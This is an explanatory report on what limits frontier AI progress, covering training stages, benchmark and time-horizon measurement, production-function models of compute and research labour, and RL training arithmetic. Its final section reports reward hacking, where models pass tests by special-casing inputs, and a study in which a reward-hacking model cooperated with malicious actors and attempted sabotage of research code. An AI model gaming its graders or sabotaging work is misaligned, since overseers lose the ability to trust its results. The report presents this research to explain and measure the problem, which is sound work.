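# Bottlenecks in frontier AI progress: training environments, long context and data, and how the binding constraint shifts

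## How frontier models are trained and how their progress is measured

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each new model needs computing power (compute), text, human judgement, simulated workplaces where it can practise, and the capacity to keep track of a long task. Usually one or two of these inputs, called bottlenecks, limit progress more than the rest. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them, describe making practice tasks as "a key bottleneck for scaling capabilities".

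Knowing the current bottleneck may not tell a forecaster how fast AI will improve, because AI companies spend heavily on whatever they are short of, and the bottleneck can shift as a result. The answer depends on what goes into a model at each stage of its development and on what researchers measure when they report that models have improved.

### From text to agent

A model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network, which repeatedly predicts the next token, a piece of text that is on average somewhat shorter than an English word. After each prediction, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually followed more probable. Nobody has to mark the answers, because the text already contains them.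 Pretraining can therefore use as much of its two inputs, text and compute, as the developer can collect or pay for. The resulting network has wide knowledge and can continue almost any passage plausibly, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

The developer then trains the network further, still by next-token prediction, on a smaller set of selected data: carefully written documents, worked solutions, and examples of good answers to requests. Developers call this midtraining when it resembles a late phase of pretraining, and supervised fine-tuning when the data are examples of the behaviour they want. The scarce input here is human labels, meaning demonstrations, rankings and corrections by skilled people. Models also supply some of the examples. Barber and Denain report that developers take successful attempts at practice tasks and train on them as if they were demonstrations, which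 is useful when a good attempt is easy to get but a reliable way of scoring attempts is not.

The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, the attempts are scored, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Much of the recent work uses verifiable rewards, which a program can compute by checking a maths answer against the known one or running tests on a piece of code. Barber and Denain trace the current wave to OpenAI's o1, a model trained on maths and coding problems of this sort, whose first versions appeared in September 2024. Developers have since widened the range of tasks and put more compute into each round. In pretraining, the network gets a training signal at every token, while in RL an attempt at a coding task may run to many thousands of tokens and yield a single score at the end. Each score therefore takes a lot of compute,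 and the model learns nothing useful from it if the task was a bad one. So RL needs tasks and environments in which the model can carry them out, as well as compute.

Finally, the developer deploys the model, increasingly as an agent that acts over many steps instead of giving one reply. A program called the scaffold gives the model tools such as a command line or a web browser, carries out the actions it chooses and returns the results. Each step uses more compute and takes up context. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during the job, so the agent can use what it found earlier only if that information is still in its context or in a file it can reopen.

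In practice, developers go back and forth between the stages and differ in how much they emphasize each one. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the frontier tend to favor supervised fine-tuning, because a large RL pipeline is hard to build and examples are easy to add to a training mix.

### One coding task from start to finish

Barber and Denain's first example of what developers train models on is fixing a bug in a repository, a folder that holds a program's code and the history of every change to it. The repository includes automatic tests, one of which currently fails. The bug might be, for example, that a booking program rejects 29 February as an invalid date.

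The training environment is the software world in which the model acts: an operating system, a snapshot of the repository, and tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. It determines which actions the model can take and what each one changes. The task consists of an instruction ("fix the date bug so that the tests pass") and a grader, the procedure that scores the attempt. Here the grader is a short program that runs the tests. People in the industry use these terms loosely, and some would call the environment and task together an environment.

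One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. For example, the model receives the instruction and a description of its tools, and writes a command to run the tests. The environment runs them and returns an error message. The model opens the file named in the message, finds a check that allows February only 28 days, and rewrites it. It runs the tests again. The leap-year test now passes, but a test that 29 February 2023 is rejected now fails, because the new check accepts the 29th in every year. The model adds the leap-year rule, reruns the tests and reports that it has finished. The grader then gives the rollout a score of 1 if the test that originally failed now passes and the tests that originally passed still do, and 0 otherwise.

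The instruction, each command, each error message and the full text of each opened file go into one growing record, which the model uses to choose its next step. This record has to fit in the context window, the largest number of tokens that the model accepts at once. If an average step adds 2,000 tokens, a rollout of 100 steps needs 200,000. Fixing a small date bug takes far fewer, but a week's work on an unfamiliar code base could easily need that many. If the record exceeds the window, the scaffold has to discard or summarise the older part.

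During RL, the developer runs many rollouts of the same task and trains the model towards those that scored well. The developer can use the same setup to evaluate the model by recording the scores without updating the weights. Deployment usually has no grader, so the user has to judge how good the work is.

### Putting many tests on one scale

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a common score. Any single benchmark helps compare models only for a while, because models get similar scores when the tasks are far too hard or too easy. GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI models, would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, even though GPT-2 was much better. Two strong recent models would both score near the top of an easy test.

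Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by estimating the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. They assume that

score of model *m* on benchmark *b* = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)),

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b determines how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. With α_b = 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores about 73%, and a model two units above it about 88%. Overlaps do the rest. If one group of models took an easy test and a middling one, and a later group took the middling test and a hard one, the middling test ties all of them to one scale. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores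 from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave the fit no dates and no figures for compute, so whatever trend appears over time comes from the scores.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), maintained by the research group Epoch AI, grew out of this work. Its units are arbitrary. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and that every other model's margin of error is relative to those two. In Epoch AI's data from September 2026, GPT-4 as released in March 2023 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162, with a 90% interval from 159 to 166. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so a score of 162 does not mean that a model is a quarter better than one at 130.

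A single number also hides specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did unusually well on the image benchmark. The index also reflects the biases of the benchmarks it combines, which probably lean towards maths and reasoning.

Once capability is measured on a scale, better methods can be quantified by their compute multiplier, the factor by which they reduce the compute needed to reach the same performance. If the old recipe took six months on a given cluster of chips and a new recipe produces an equally good model in one, the multiplier is 6. To estimate the multiplier across the industry, Ho and colleagues write capability as C = k log F + b, where F is the compute spent on training, k sets how much capability rises with a given proportional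 increase in compute, and b is the quality of the recipe. Improving the recipe by Δb then cuts the compute needed for a fixed capability by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

The least reliable part of the estimate is k. They estimated it from families of models that share a recipe but differ in size, and had enough data for only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama. Their central estimate is a multiplier of about 6 per year, but the estimates for the three families range from 1 (no improvement) to 50. The formula also assumes that a better recipe helps small and large training runs in the same proportion, which they could not test. Any compute multiplier quoted for the whole field should therefore carry a wide margin of error.

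### Time horizons

ECI points have no everyday meaning, but the time horizon, which the Berkeley non-profit METR introduced in 2025, expresses an AI agent's ability in hours of skilled human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the agent is expected to succeed with a stated probability, usually 50%.

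METR computes it from a collection of self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with an automatic grader. It pays skilled people to attempt the tasks against the clock and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one success in an hour and another in four hours make a two-hour task. Then the agent attempts every task several times. Short tasks mostly succeed and long ones mostly fail, and METR draws a logistic curve through the results:

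probability of success = σ(β (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The same curve gives the horizon at other levels of reliability. For example, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon when β = 1, and a sixteenth when the curve is shallower, with β = 0.5.

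A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person two hours. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The time is based on a capable newcomer without background knowledge of the project, not an engineer who has maintained it for years. Success also varies among tasks of the same length, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. When METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

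The two progress measures agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 ECI points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the horizon when the index launched.

### Where the time horizon is weak

The most obvious problem with measuring time horizons is the shortage of long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version, has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. No task is longer than 30 hours. Once an agent succeeds at most of the tasks, the few it fails give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate falls. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, which has an estimated horizon of about 12 hours and a 95% interval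 from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour estimate literally. By May 2026, METR was warning that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

Human completion times are uncertain even for shorter tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that 29% of the tasks rely on an expert's estimate because usable measurements were missing. In a March analysis of its own modelling choices, METR (2026) judged that four fifths of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. These errors do not simply cancel, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately those whose times were overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the best models. One attempted correction lowered those horizons by around 30%, though METR could not rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. ErnestScribbler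 (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that horizons are also biased downward because METR's averages leave out people who tried a task and failed. Accounting for them raises horizons by 28 to 47%. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in all of these variations. The growth rate therefore appears more reliable than the level, although METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, a bias that ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test.

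The choice of tasks affects how fast time horizons appear to grow. When METR moved to version 1.1, adding 73 tasks and removing 15, GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth. A few tasks can also greatly change the estimate for a single model. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to just over seven if METR leaves out publicly available tasks, almost entirely because of its high scores on a few optimisation problems.

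The estimated horizon also depends on the shape of the curve fitted to the results. When METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better. Without the occasional failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply. Nguyen and Fithian, who are statisticians, instead estimated the curve's shape from the data and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long are about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same on METR's chart.

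A last weakness is that version 1.1 contains only work that a program can check, which is also the work that RL with verifiable rewards trains best. METR found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's revision of the measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the revision adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

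## What makes an input a bottleneck

The ECI and the time horizon measure how much models have improved, but not which input limited that improvement. Economists identify the limiting input with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. Here the output, Y, is the amount of useful training a developer can do in a year. Under Ho and colleagues' logarithmic formula, models gain about the same number of ECI points every year if Y grows by the same factor every year.

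### From fixed proportions to easy substitution

In the simplest production function, training needs its inputs in fixed proportions:

Y = min(C, E).

Here C is compute and E is the supply of training environments, measured so that each unit of compute needs one unit of environments. If C = 1 and E = 4, then Y = 1, and three quarters of the environments sit unused. Doubling compute doubles Y, while doubling environments adds nothing. Economists call such inputs strict complements.

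Developers usually have more room than that. One that is short of environments can run more attempts in each, or use spare compute for pretraining. The constant-elasticity form, CES for short, allows for this:

Y = (Σ a_i X_i^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where X_i is the quantity of input i, a_i is its weight (the weights add up to 1), and ρ, which is never above 1, sets how easily one input can replace another. As ρ falls towards minus infinity, the formula turns into the strict minimum. At ρ = 1 it is a weighted sum, and a developer can swap one input for another freely. In between, at ρ = 0, it becomes the product of the inputs, each raised to the power of its weight, which economists call Cobb–Douglas.

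Published estimates usually give the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. This elasticity is the percentage by which a cost-conscious buyer changes the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1.

The formula also gives an exact meaning to "bottleneck". Raising input i by 1%, with everything else fixed, raises Y by s_i per cent, where

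s_i = a_i X_i^ρ / Σ a_j X_j^ρ.

The bottleneck is the input with the largest share, s_i. These shares add up to 1, so an input can only become more of a bottleneck if the others together become less of one. For two equally weighted inputs at 1 and 4, with ρ = −1, the terms are 0.5 and 0.125, so the shares are 80% and 20%. Y is then 1.6, and doubling the scarce input raises Y by 67%, while doubling the plentiful one raises it by 11%.

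Scarcity has this effect only when ρ is negative. At ρ = 0 the two shares are 50% each, however unequal the quantities. At ρ = 0.5 the scarce input's share drops to a third, so the developer gains more from increasing the abundant input by a given percentage.

### When the bottleneck moves

Suppose compute starts at 1 and grows fourfold a year, while environments start at 4 and grow twofold a year. After two years both equal 16. Under strict complements, the bottleneck is compute until then and environments afterwards, so Y grows fourfold a year for the first two years and twofold a year after that. This slowdown halves the yearly gain in ECI points. The table shows the factor by which Y grows each year for different values of ρ, with equal weights.

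| Year | Strict complements | ρ = −1 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.6 |

With ρ = −1, the bottleneck still shifts from one input to the other at the end of the second year, but growth slows too gradually for the date to be visible on a chart of Y. At ρ = 0, growth does not slow at all. When the inputs are perfect substitutes, growth speeds up because the faster-growing input makes up more and more of the total.

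The example also assumes that the developer keeps splitting its spending the same way. Under strict complements, it would have 64 units of compute and 32 of environments by the end of year three, so half its compute would be idle. This would give it a strong reason to move money from compute to environments. If it had moved enough at the end of year two for both inputs to triple each year, Y would have tripled each year instead of doubling. Whether it can achieve this depends on how long the scarce input takes to expand.

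### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use a special case of the same arithmetic to work out how much a program gains when one part of it runs faster. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest does not change, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose AI makes 80% of a research project ten times faster. The project then takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. The other 20% of the work now takes up 71% of the project's time, so doubling its speed would raise the overall speed-up to 5.6, whereas doubling the speed of the automated part would raise it only to 4.2. Even if the automated part took no time, the overall speed-up would be only 5.

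This is the CES formula with ρ = −1, where X_i is the speed of each kind of work and a_i is the fraction of time it originally took. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the effect in an interview with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*. He said that a model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times more productive, because the tasks where the model is weaker slow down the rest.

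### Four meanings of one word

People use "bottleneck" for at least four claims, which lead to different forecasts. The weakest is that an input is currently the scarcest, meaning it has the largest share s_i. Barber and Denain make this kind of claim when they describe practice tasks as a key bottleneck. Some input always has the largest share, or ties for it, so the claim is compatible with any growth rate.

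An input can also slow progress without stopping it. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of agents' time horizon, so each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long.

A hard ceiling is much more restrictive. If ρ is negative and one input stays fixed at X, increasing the others can't raise Y above a^(1/ρ) X, where a is the fixed input's weight. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this to AI research with compute held constant and research labour growing without limit. With equal weights, the fastest possible pace is twice today's if ρ = −1, about 6 times if ρ = −0.4, 32 times if ρ = −0.2 and 1,024 times if ρ = −0.1. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling. If compute keeps growing, the ceiling rises with it, and compute is only a drag on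 progress.

The technology itself can also impose a ceiling. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the chip's maximum efficiency, better code can at most double its speed. For this reason, they expect AI-driven research to produce "growth spurts". If AI improves one of two necessary algorithms, progress may accelerate until that algorithm nears its limit or the other accounts for most of the cost.

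The last claim is that models lack some ability that no current input supplies. Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, gave Patel an example when asked why the world might still have no superintelligence in 2036. Models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment but still fail to generalise beyond it, and nobody might have worked out how to make them keep learning on the job. Millidge thought this unlikely. If it did happen, no X_i in the formula would represent the missing ability, and someone would have to invent a new method, which is much harder to schedule than buying chips.

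### Telling them apart

The most direct test is to increase one input and see how much more progress follows. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many advances they make. Cunningham and colleagues would randomise both staff and compute, replacing some of the staff with AI agents to save money. As a cheaper substitute, they suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If the two inputs were 1 and 4, with ρ = −1, accurate managers would answer 67% for doubling the scarcer input, 11% for doubling the other and 100% for doubling both.

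Managers may misjudge the bottleneck, and a small-scale experiment can point to the wrong one because some methods are only worthwhile in large training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) describes a comparison between the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute for the same performance in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and 26 times less in runs 30 times larger. A team with a small budget would have underrated the transformer. The comparison stops at 10^18 operations, and its conclusions about frontier models rely on extrapolating its trends by five orders of magnitude. Testing those conclusions directly would take about as much compute as a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford.

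Spending is easier to observe. A company that minimises its costs will keep buying an input until the last dollar spent on it yields as much as the last dollar spent on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its s_i, if doubling every input doubles output. Ho and Whitfill use this result to estimate that 1% more experimental compute raises OpenAI's research effort by about 0.67%, because compute makes up roughly 59 to 75% of its research budget.

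The inference fails if a company cannot buy all the chips it wants at the going price. It then spends less on compute than compute is worth to it, so its budget understates the bottleneck. A company can also be wrong about what helps, in which case its budget reflects its beliefs rather than what actually helps. Even a perfectly chosen budget gives only the current value of s_i. A compute share of 67% could stay fixed, as under Cobb–Douglas, or rise towards 100% as labour becomes abundant.

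Idle capacity would be convincing evidence of strict complements, since the surplus of the plentiful input would go unused. But chips are expensive, and companies find other uses for them. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A fully busy cluster can therefore still hold much more compute than its owner can use well. Idle chips don't necessarily mean a surplus of compute either, because the cause may be a breakdown or a delayed power connection.

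The remaining test is how researchers spend their time. If AI speeds up coding and researchers then spend most of their day on something else, coding and the other work are probably complements. METR researcher Kwa (2026) applied this test to Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, code output could at most double, because even instant coding would only double the time available for other work. An eightfold rise therefore rules out fixed proportions, as long as a line of code is as useful as before.

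Milder complementarity could fit, but only if coding sped up greatly. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, each hour of coding would have to produce 23 times as much code as before, and coding would take up only 17% of working time. Kwa considers both figures too extreme and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. For elasticities from 0.5 to 2, eight times as much code implies 2.75 to 2.91 times as much research output per person.

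Time and code output can both mislead. AI may write longer code for the same job, and researchers may build tools they barely need because building them has become easy or fun. Kwa lowers the central estimate to about 2.5 for reasons like these. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its controlled experiment on programmers, it also could not trust the hours logged by people who ran several agents at once. Many programmers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. In the earlier experiment, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

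### Can research labour replace experimental compute?

AI systems could soon supply research labour much faster than anyone can build data centres. If labour and experimental compute are complements, a shortage of compute will limit what that extra labour can achieve. If they are substitutes, AI could speed up its own development on existing hardware, a scenario researchers call a software intelligence explosion.

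Even the present shares are in dispute. Ho and Whitfill's figure of 0.67 for compute would make compute the bottleneck. Kwa cites a rough estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, which would make labour the bottleneck. If AI made each researcher 2.8 times as productive, research would go about 1.8 times as fast on Greenblatt's numbers and 1.4 times as fast on Ho and Whitfill's. The estimates may differ partly because they count labour differently, since Greenblatt's exponent applies to making researchers faster, while a salary budget mostly pays for more researchers.

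These are guesses about the shares, and both assume a Cobb–Douglas form. For the elasticity itself, the debate long relied on data from manufacturing. Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated an elasticity between labour and capital of about 0.7 in US manufacturing, which corresponds to ρ of about −0.4, and *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) gives their later range as 0.5 to 0.7. No one knows whether these estimates apply to experiments on neural networks.

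*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate, based on data from AI companies, of how easily compute and labor substitute for each other. The data cover wages, headcounts, chip prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period, and the companies responded by using about 2.6% more compute per employee for every 1% fall in its relative price. This implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means the two substitute easily.

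They then redefined the compute input as the number of experiments near the size of a frontier model that a company could afford. Frontier models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as chips got cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean the inputs are strict complements. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions depending on how the compute input is defined.

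Neither estimate is very reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for that year, in which experiments took 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute and final training runs took 10%. An error in the assumed ratio would cancel out if it were constant, but not if the true ratio changed over time. The assumption weakens the second estimate most because it fixes in advance the number of frontier-sized experiments, whose response to prices Whitfill and Wu wanted to measure.

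The first estimate is also fragile. It falls to 1.49 (standard error 0.67) when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when chip prices are calculated differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive.

Better data would not settle which definition of the compute input is right. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) identifies the crux as whether important algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. If they do, researchers can test ideas with little compute, and every gain in efficiency lets them run more tests on the same chips. If researchers have to test near the frontier, efficiency gains don't let them run more tests, because a better algorithm improves the frontier model and the experiment by the same factor.

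Forethought argues that frontier-sized experiments cannot be essential to algorithmic progress, because progress did not slow over the past decade even though the number of such experiments that anyone could run fell. The number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This argument would be strong if measured algorithmic progress came only from new ideas, but in the comparison Epoch AI describes, most of the gain since the LSTM came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale: the transformer, and a better balance between model size and training data. Bigger training runs could therefore have kept the measured trend going while good ideas became scarcer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) raises the same problem, that software and compute grew together and nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

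The estimates also leave out most of what would change if AI did the research. They measure the number of researchers, but AI researchers might also think faster or better than people, and Forethought expects those gains to run into the compute limit less quickly than gains from extra headcount. Long-run elasticities also tend to be higher, because a laboratory that cannot do much with many new staff at first can redesign its work around them over time. For these reasons Forethought puts ρ between −0.2 and 0. However, in a July 2026 report summarised in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing up research and recombining the results could cap progress even with millions of virtual researchers.

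More data of the existing kind may not help much in estimating ρ, because the candidate values give nearly the same predictions for small changes in inputs. Forethought notes that economists often estimate ρ where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling research labour speeds up research by 41% if ρ = 0 and by 38% if ρ = −0.4, a difference far too small to detect in 27 company-years. If labour rises 1,000-fold, research goes 32 times as fast if ρ = 0 and about 5 times as fast if ρ = −0.4.

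## How an agent learns from a training environment, and why quality matters

A developer can spend the same compute on two training environments and get a better coding agent from one, but no improvement or an agent that cheats from the other. The formula Y = min(C, E) omits this difference because it counts all environments equally. The results differ because of how RL uses scores to change the weights.

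### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used RL algorithm for language models, and its arithmetic is simple enough to do by hand. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with PPO, the older standard. PPO trains a second network to predict how well an attempt will go, then compares the result with the prediction. GRPO doesn't need a second network because it compares several attempts at the same task with one another.

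The model first attempts one task, such as fixing the leap-year bug, several times. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The grader gives attempt *i* a reward r_i, here 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The training program then calculates the attempt's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − m) / (s + δ),

where m is the mean reward of the group, s is its standard deviation, and δ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Finally, the program adjusts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable and those in attempts with a negative advantage less so, in proportion to the advantage. It limits how far one update can go, because the scores describe attempts made with the old weights. As Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, explain, training applies only to tokens that the model wrote. Error messages and file contents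 affect what the model does next, but it does not learn to predict them.

Suppose one of eight attempts succeeds. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) = 0.331. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.331 = +2.65, and each failure gets −0.125/0.331 = −0.38. The table gives the advantages for other results.

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
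|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

The rarer outcome gets the larger adjustment. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rollouts the developer paid for.

### Tasks of the right difficulty

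If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success is 15% for 8 attempts, 73% for 64 and 92% for 128. These figures fit the thresholds used by the people Barber and Denain interviewed, several of whom wanted a pass rate of at least 2 to 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task with a 0.1% pass rate would produce a success in only 6% of groups of 64 attempts, so almost all the compute used on it would be wasted.

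When a task's pass rate is zero, the developer also can't tell whether the task is hard or impossible. One founder dealt with this by having another person solve the task without seeing the answer. Developers may still want some tasks with a 0% pass rate, because these can become learnable once the model has improved on easier ones.

When a task is easy, a group of attempts is useful only if at least one fails. With eight attempts per group, 94% of groups have mixed results at a 70% pass rate, 34% at 95% and 8% at 99%. One interviewee suggested dropping a task at a pass rate of around 70%, long before it stops producing a training signal. This is probably because the model can gain at most 30 more percentage points on that task, while it could use the same number of rollouts to learn something it can rarely do. A stock of tasks therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, and the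 developer has to keep replacing it.

*RLVE* (Zeng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of this replacement by using 400 environments that generate endless problems of adjustable difficulty. In one, for example, the model sorts a list of numbers that gets longer at each level. Whenever the model gets at least 90% of the hardest current problems right, the environment adds a harder level.

They tested this on sorting and multiplication problems with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a model with 7 billion weights. With difficulty fixed between levels 0 and 1, the share of problems with mixed results eventually fell to zero and learning stopped. With a range of 0 to 100, the share stayed above zero but was low, because most problems were too hard. Adaptive difficulty kept the share highest and gave better results on 50 environments that the model had not trained in. When they trained models on 256 environments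 at once, the highest level reached in each environment after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12, so no single fixed setting would have suited every environment.

Developers can also make an existing environment harder or easier without rebuilding it. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts a layer of software between the agent and the environment. If the agent has to put a clean mug on a desk in a simulated house, this layer can make the task harder by hiding the mug in a drawer, or easier by washing it in advance. An AI system looks at where the agent fails and writes changes that target those weaknesses, but keeps the original grader.

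Training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on modified environments instead of the originals raised its success rate from 81.4 to 87.9% on household tasks of familiar types, but lowered it from 89.6 to 88.8% on unfamiliar types. In a simulated online shop, success rose from 66.0 to 67.4%. Most of the paper's other results involve no weight updates. Instead, the agent receives written lessons drawn from earlier attempts. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from public repositories, lessons from modified environments gave a success rate of 52.6%, against 49.9% for lessons from the originals. The standard deviation was about 2.6 points for each, so part of that gap could be chance.

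### When the grader rewards the wrong attempts

Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at hard bugs. It fixes the bug in 20 of them, and in another 30 it passes the tests by using an exploit, such as special-casing the test inputs. The grader gives all 50 a score of 1. Although only 3% of all attempts cheated, 60% of the attempts that training reinforces did.

The same exploit does less damage on easier tasks. If the model had genuinely solved 30% of the tasks, cheating would make up only 9% of the passes. The hard tasks that developers most want therefore need the strictest graders. An exploit may also work on every task with the same flaw, while each bug needs its own fix. Training on many such tasks can therefore reinforce the exploit more consistently than any one honest solution.

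Graders can also reject good work. If the grader in the first example failed half of the genuine fixes, cheating's share of the passes would rise to 75%. A crash in the environment can also make a correct attempt count as a failure. When two of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt should get an advantage of +1.73. If one of them crashes before grading, it gets −0.38 instead, and the model learns to avoid a correct solution. Du and colleagues therefore give no weight to attempts that fail because of the infrastructure.

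Researchers can measure how often a model exploits loopholes by giving it impossible tasks, with tests that contradict the instructions. A solution that follows the instructions fails these tests, so any pass is a hack. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The researchers first gave some copies "character training", meant to instil particular values, and then trained them by RL in coding environments with loopholes. The character training did not prevent reward hacking.

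The damage may extend beyond coding tasks. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and Redwood Research (2025) trained a model in coding environments that Anthropic uses for its products. The model learned to reward hack, then cooperated with malicious actors and attempted sabotage, including of the research project's own code. The researchers had taught it about reward-hacking strategies beforehand, so the experiment shows what can follow from hacking, but not how often a model would discover the hacks unaided.

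Reward hacking does not necessarily become easier to prevent as models improve. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four artificial scenarios with deliberate loopholes, in which more capable models took shortcuts more often. Barber and Denain report that models have become better at avoiding reward hacking over the past year, though their interviewees still named it as the main quality concern. Both findings can be true if stronger models find more exploits while developers get better at training them not to use them.

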